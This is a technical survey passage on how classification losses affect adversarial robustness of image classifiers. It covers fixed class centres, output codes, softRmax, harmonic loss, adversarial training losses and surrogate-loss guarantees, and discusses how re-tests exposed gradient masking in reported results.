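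Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, applied a similar loss to the features $g(x)$ that a network computes in its last hidden layer:

$$\tfrac12\lVert g(x)-\mu_y\rVert^2$$

The centres $\mu_k$ all have length 10, lie as far apart as possible and stay fixed during training. The network predicts the class with the nearest centre.

Their argument concerns the density of training examples. Earlier work had suggested that robust classifiers need much more data than ordinary ones. Nobody can make a fixed set of images denser, but a loss can pack their features together, so that each image has many neighbours of its own class. Pang and colleagues define density as the number of training points in a thin region divided by the region's volume. For class $k$, with $N_k$ examples and $d$ feature dimensions, they derive a density at loss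 $C$ proportional to

$$\frac{N_k\,p_k(C)}{C^{(d-1)/2}}$$

where $p_k$ is the distribution of the loss within the class. (The volume of a thin spherical shell gives an exponent of $(d-2)/2$, which doesn't affect the argument.) As the loss falls, the features crowd around the centre. Cross-entropy depends only on differences between logits, so features with a low loss can spread over an unbounded region. Pang and colleagues add that its density depends on how many examples share both a class and a strongest rival class. In ImageNet, with 1.3 million images and 1,000 classes, that is about 1.3 examples on average, compared with 1,300 per class.

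This density among features may not protect against an attacker, who changes pixels. Nar and colleagues similarly found that a wide margin in feature space did not produce one in input space. *Softmax-based Classification is k-means Clustering* (Hess, Duivesteijn and Mocanu, 2020) shows that a softmax layer is generally already a nearest-centre classifier if the features have at least $K-1$ dimensions. Adding the same vector to the weights of all $K$ classes adds the same amount to every logit, so the prediction doesn't change. One can generally choose this vector so that all the weight vectors have equal length, and the largest logit then belongs to the class whose weight vector is nearest to the features. Fixing the centres therefore allows no new kind of boundary, and any gain must come from how the loss trains the earlier layers.

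With ten classes, the centres are 14.9 apart, so features within a distance of 1 from their centre must move at least 6.5 to come closer to another. An attack that changes each pixel value by up to 8/255 can move a CIFAR-10 image by a Euclidean distance of up to 1.74. It therefore can't change the prediction for such features if the earlier layers magnify changes less than 3.7 times, but a small loss on the training images doesn't ensure that they stay below this limit.

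Pang and colleagues reported the following accuracies on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. For the networks with fixed centres, PGD used the new loss instead of cross-entropy.

| Training | Unaltered images | Untargeted PGD, 10 steps | Untargeted PGD, 50 steps | Targeted PGD, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 92.9% | 3.7% | 3.6% | at most 1% |
| Random fixed centres | 92.3% | 29.2% | 18.4% | 20.9% |
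| Well-spread fixed centres | 92.7% | 36.0% | 24.8% | 26.6% |
| Adversarial, cross-entropy | 83.7% | 49.7% | 47.8% | 69.8% |
| Adversarial, well-spread fixed centres | 83.0% | 54.8% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

They also ran SPSA, and accuracy fell from 57% to 37% as they raised the number of samples per gradient estimate from 128 to 8,192. The final figure was close to the 36% under ten-step PGD, which they took as evidence against gradient masking. However, both attacks maximise the same loss, so the agreement shows only that the computed gradient is accurate. If maximising that loss leads away from the nearest error, both attacks can miss it. The untargeted version of the loss has this flaw, because features can move away from their own class centre without approaching another.

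Tramèr and colleagues re-tested the defence in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). When they treated the negative distances as logits, the largest was near 0 and the rest near −200. This gap is close to the squared distance between two centres, about 222, and is well past the point where the cross-entropy gradient underflows in 32-bit arithmetic. Dividing the logits by a large constant lowered accuracy only from 24% to 18%, so saturation accounted for a small part of the apparent robustness. They then minimised the squared distance to each wrong centre in turn and counted an image as robust only if it survived every attempt. Accuracy fell below 0.5% with a budget of 0.031.

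Pang and colleagues had used the same targeted loss, so trying every wrong class probably explains much of the difference between their result and the re-test's. If one targeted attack leaves 26.6% of images correctly classified, nine independent attacks would leave almost none. Real attacks aren't independent, but the example shows how much testing one target per image can overstate robustness. The re-test's starting accuracy of 24% matches the network without adversarial training, so it doesn't settle whether fixed centres help when combined with adversarial training.

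### Output codes

In 2019, Verma and Swami proposed using a binary codeword as the target for each class. A separate network learns each bit, and the classifier picks the class whose codeword is nearest to their combined output. Four bits are enough to tell ten classes apart, so a longer code is redundant, and a few wrong bits need not change the prediction. Because each network learns a different division of the classes, an attack that works on one might fail on the others.

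Each network ends in a sigmoid, which saturates when the network predicts a bit confidently, whether or not the prediction is right. The published code then took a logarithm, applied a softmax and took another logarithm to compute the cross-entropy. Tramèr and colleagues call this sequence exceptionally unstable numerically.

Verma and Swami reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.031 and nearly 40% with a budget of 0.5. The second figure can't reflect true robustness, because an attacker with a budget of 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so a classifier given the same image every time is right at most 10% of the time.

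Tramèr and colleagues re-tested the model by removing the sigmoids and the first logarithm and attacking the logit difference. Accuracy at a perturbation bound of 0.031 fell below 20%. It fell below 5% when they targeted each of the nine wrong classes from five random starting points and counted a success at any step of the attack. Most of the apparent robustness therefore came from saturated or unstable outputs, and a smaller part came from an attack that stopped too early.

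### Polynomial outputs

Wang and Loog (2022), in *Enhancing Classifier Conservativeness and Robustness by Polynomiality*, kept the logarithmic loss and replaced the exponential. Their function, softRmax, is

$$p_i=\frac{1/\lVert z-e_i\rVert^2}{\sum_k 1/\lVert z-e_k\rVert^2}$$

where $z$ is the vector of logits and $e_i$ has a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. The motivation comes from the Gaussian derivation of the softmax. Wang and Loog replaced the Gaussian densities with a function that falls off as the inverse square of the distance, like the tail of a Cauchy distribution.

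For given logits, softRmax predicts the same class as softmax, because the $e_i$ nearest to the logit vector $z$ is always the one with the largest $z_i$. The probabilities behave very differently, as the following table shows for an image of a cat.

| Logits for cat, dog and frog | Probability of cat, softmax | Probability of cat, softRmax |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.58 | 1 |
| 3, 1, −1 | 0.87 | 0.49 |
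| 30, 10, −10 | 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.35 |

With softRmax, the loss reaches zero at finite logits, and enlarging them further raises it. The gradient also fades more slowly near the optimum. For an output close to its target, its length is approximately

$$\sqrt{2(K-1)(1-p_y)}$$

With ten classes and a correct-class probability of 1 − 10⁻¹⁰, this is about 4 × 10⁻⁵, while the softmax gradient is about 10⁻¹⁰.

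Wang and Loog give two reasons why this should help. One is that training should move the decision boundaries farther from the data. A softmax network can lower its loss by making its weights larger, after which the gradients shrink and a badly placed boundary hardly moves. A softRmax network has to keep its logits near the targets, so it can lower the loss only by widening the margin. On two small artificial datasets, the boundary moved away from the points. On images, Wang and Loog estimated the margin from the size of the gradient relative to the logit margin. The estimated margins were larger for softRmax, though these estimates rely on the network being nearly linear around each image.

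Their other reason is that an attack that maximises this loss may push an image away from the boundary. Far from all the targets, every class has nearly the same probability, so the loss is high even when the prediction is correct. In the cat example, the boundary point with logits of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 has a loss of 0.85, while logits of 30, 10 and −10 still give the right answer but have a loss of 1.06. Wang and Loog count this as robustness and deny that it is gradient obfuscation, because the loss surface isn't rough. But it is still gradient masking, because the gradient leads the attack in the wrong direction.

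Ingendaa (2024) repeated the experiments for a bachelor's thesis, *Analysis and exploration of polynomial activation function*, which Loog supervised. The basic iterative method (BIM) in the table is PGD without a random start. The black-box attack transfers images from a substitute network. The average-sample attack shifts an image from the mean of its own class towards the mean of another, without using a gradient.

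| Data and attack | Softmax, original | softRmax, original | Softmax, replication | softRmax, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, BIM, 10 steps | 53.49% | 69.73% | 92.25% | 59.32% |
| MNIST, targeted, white-box | 10.94% | 52.02% | 58.17% | 82.52% |
| MNIST, average-sample | 24.99% | 47.80% | 92.73% | 82.55% |
| CIFAR-10, BIM, 10 steps | 10.39% | 44.25% | 6.32% | 50.97% |
| CIFAR-10, BIM, 50 steps | – | – | 0.57% | 26.28% |
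| CIFAR-10, targeted, white-box | – | – | 12.30% | 50.57% |
| CIFAR-10, targeted, black-box | – | – | 44.09% | 41.18% |

The BIM budget was 0.1. For the targeted and average-sample attacks, the replication used budgets of 0.5 on MNIST and 0.3 on CIFAR-10. Wang and Loog didn't state their budgets for these attacks, so the columns aren't directly comparable on those rows. Ingendaa also used a pretrained network for CIFAR-10 because training one from scratch had failed.

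The replication confirmed a large gain against white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 but found none against black-box attacks. On CIFAR-10, the black-box attack damaged the softRmax network more than the white-box attack, which is a classic sign of gradient masking. Wang and Loog's own MNIST results show the same sign, since the crude average-sample attack was more effective than the white-box one. Ingendaa reads the 50-step result as evidence against masking because softRmax still did far better than softmax. But softRmax's accuracy had halved between steps 10 and 50, so more steps might have lowered it further.

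Two other attacks in the thesis search for the smallest change that causes an error. DeepFool follows the gradients of the logits, so it bypasses the softRmax function. It needed changes about five times larger for softRmax than for softmax on CIFAR-10, and 27% larger on MNIST. The Boundary Attack uses only the predicted class, and on MNIST it needed changes 21% smaller for softRmax than for softmax. SoftRmax's advantage under DeepFool on MNIST therefore probably reflects a less efficient attack. The Boundary Attack was too slow for CIFAR-10, and neither study ran AutoAttack, so softRmax may still be somewhat more robust than softmax on that dataset.

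A newer loss of similar form, introduced by Baek, Liu and colleagues in *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models* (2025), makes the probability of a class proportional to $1/d_i^{\,n}$, where $d_i$ is the distance from the features to a learned class centre and $n$ is a fixed exponent. Multiplying all the features and centres by the same factor leaves the probabilities unchanged, so growing weights can't lower the loss, and the optimum lies at a finite point. Saturation can still occur if $n$ is large. With two classes and features twice as close to the correct centre as to the other, the wrong class has a probability of 0.2 at $n=2$ and about 10⁻⁹ at $n=30$.

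Baek and colleagues report that models trained with the harmonic loss are more interpretable, need less data and show less grokking. *Rethinking the Harmonic Loss via Non-Euclidean Distance Layers* (2026) extends the comparison to other distances and covers accuracy, interpretability and energy use. None of this work measures adversarial robustness. The harmonic probabilities also become nearly equal far from all the centres, so an attack on this loss could be misdirected, as it is with softRmax. A sound test would move the features towards each wrong centre in turn.

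### The loss in adversarial training

Adversarial training computes the loss on attacked inputs, which have smaller logit margins than the originals. In the 2 × 2 classifier, an attack with a budget of 0.2 reduces the cat's lead from 2 to 0.4 and its probability from 0.867 to 0.554. The gradient on the cat logit more than triples, from 0.13 to 0.45. If all the logits are ten times larger, the gradient is about 2 × 10⁻⁹ for the original image and 0.018 for the attacked one.

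The logits are also under less pressure to grow. With a budget of 0.3, which exceeds the input margin, the attacked image is misclassified with a loss of 1.05. Multiplying the logits by ten raises this loss to about 4. Large logits therefore increase the training loss as long as enough attacked training images remain misclassified. This fits Yu and Xu's finding that the two largest logits of a TRADES network stay within 10 of each other. Once the network classifies every attacked training image correctly, enlarging the logits can again lower the loss.

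The attacker and the defender in adversarial training need not use the same loss. Cross-entropy suits the defender because it is at least $\log 2$ on every error, so a low worst-case loss implies few errors. But an attacker that maximises cross-entropy can miss adversarial examples, which are then left out of training. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, therefore treats adversarial training as a non-zero-sum game in which the attacker maximises a logit difference and the defender minimises cross-entropy at the resulting point. Training with BETA, which is based on this idea, prevented most of the late decline in robust accuracy but did not raise its peak.

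The training losses in common use still contain a softmax. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, name cross-entropy, TRADES and MART as typical choices. TRADES minimises

$$\mathrm{CE}(z(x),y)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x_{\text{adv}})\big)$$

where the second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the outputs for the original and the attacked image, and $\beta$ sets its weight. MART gives extra weight to misclassified examples.

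Luo and colleagues studied a variant that also trains on inverse adversarial examples, which are images altered to lower the loss and raise the network's confidence. They found that this added confidence often came from the background instead of the object. Their method estimates whether each image's background helps or hurts classification and corrects the logits accordingly. They report better robustness than comparable baselines on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

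### What surrogate-loss theory guarantees

Cross-entropy is a surrogate, a loss that training can minimise in place of the error rate, which has no useful gradient. Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, studies what a small surrogate loss implies about errors. For a given set $\mathcal H$ of classifiers, such as the networks of one architecture, an $\mathcal H$-consistency bound has the form

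$$R_{\text{err}}(h)-R^*_{\text{err}}\;\le\;\Gamma\big(R_{\text{sur}}(h)-R^*_{\text{sur}}\big)$$

apart from correction terms. Here $R_{\text{err}}(h)$ is the error rate of classifier $h$, $R_{\text{sur}}(h)$ is its expected surrogate loss, and a star marks the lowest value in $\mathcal H$. On unaltered inputs, cross-entropy has such a bound. For smooth losses of this type, $\Gamma$ behaves like a square root near zero, so reducing the excess loss a hundredfold reduces the bound on the excess error tenfold.

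The guarantee does not hold under attack. Zhong proves that, for most sets of classifiers in use, no informative bound exists when the surrogate is the worst-case value of a convex loss within the attack budget. Adversarial training on cross-entropy minimises such a loss when there are two classes.

A classifier can get arbitrarily close to the lowest possible worst-case cross-entropy and still have twice the best possible error rate under attack. Suppose the data consist of one image from each of two classes, so close together that an attacker can turn both into the same third image. Every classifier then errs on at least one of them under attack, so the best possible error rate is 1/2. The lowest possible worst-case cross-entropy is $\log2\approx0.693$, which a network reaches by giving both classes equal logits everywhere. If the wrong class's logit is instead 0.01 higher near each image,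 the loss is only 0.698, but the network misclassifies both images. Shrinking that gap brings the loss as close to the optimum as desired, and both images are still misclassified.

The example depends on the overlap between the two budgets. If the classes are far enough apart for some network in $\mathcal H$ to bring the worst-case loss close to zero, the $\log2$ argument applies again and a low loss implies few errors. So the negative theorem doesn't prove that cross-entropy causes the fragility of image classifiers. Zhong also derives adversarial guarantees for some non-convex losses and for a smoothed family that includes a variant of cross-entropy. In the experiments, training with this family beat TRADES in ordinary accuracy and in robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

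Some loss remains unavoidable for any classifier. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) shows how to compute the lowest worst-case loss any classifier could reach on a given dataset, for cross-entropy and other convex losses. This minimum is $\log2$ in the two-image example. On a finite dataset, the calculation is a convex optimisation problem. Considering only small groups of classes at a time reduces the computation and still gives a valid lower bound.

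They also derive the form of the best classifier under cross-entropy:

$$f_i(\tilde x)=\frac{e^{-\psi_i(\tilde x)}}{\sum_j e^{-\psi_j(\tilde x)}},\qquad \psi_i(\tilde x)=\inf_{x}\{c(x,\tilde x)-\phi_i(x)\}$$

where $c(x,\tilde x)$ is the attacker's cost of changing $x$ into $\tilde x$, the infimum runs over the inputs of class $i$, and the functions $\phi_i$ solve the optimisation problem. This is a softmax with logits $-\psi_i$. If the cost is the distance divided by a constant $\tau$, no logit can change by more than $1/\tau$ per unit of distance. A softmax layer can therefore express an optimally robust classifier, provided that the logits vary slowly enough with the input.

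### How much the loss matters

The following comparisons all use AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255.

| Change | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy to squared error, ordinary training | 0% | 0% | Hu and colleagues |
| Ordinary to adversarial training, cross-entropy | 0% | 41.88% | Hu and colleagues |
| Three to seven attack steps during adversarial training, cross-entropy | 37.08% | 41.88% | Hu and colleagues |
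| Cross-entropy to squared error, adversarial training with three steps | 37.08% | 40.46% | Hu and colleagues |
| Cross-entropy to squared error, adversarial training with seven steps | 41.88% | 44.76% | Hu and colleagues |
| Larger network and extra data, adversarial training | 53.08% | 65.87% | Yu |

All of the results from Hu and colleagues are for a ResNet-18. At this budget, changing the loss gave no gain without adversarial training and about three points with it. Those three points may not come from the defender's loss alone, because when Hu and colleagues trained with squared error, they also changed the training attack's objective from cross-entropy to the angle. Training a third network with cross-entropy against the angle attack would separate the two effects.

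The last row compares the TRADES network with the Wide ResNet-70-16 from Yu's tests. It doesn't separate the effect of the larger network from that of the extra data, but their combined gain is about four times the gain from squared error. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 74% under AutoAttack by further increasing network size, the number of synthetic training images and computation. Their training loss still used the softmax.
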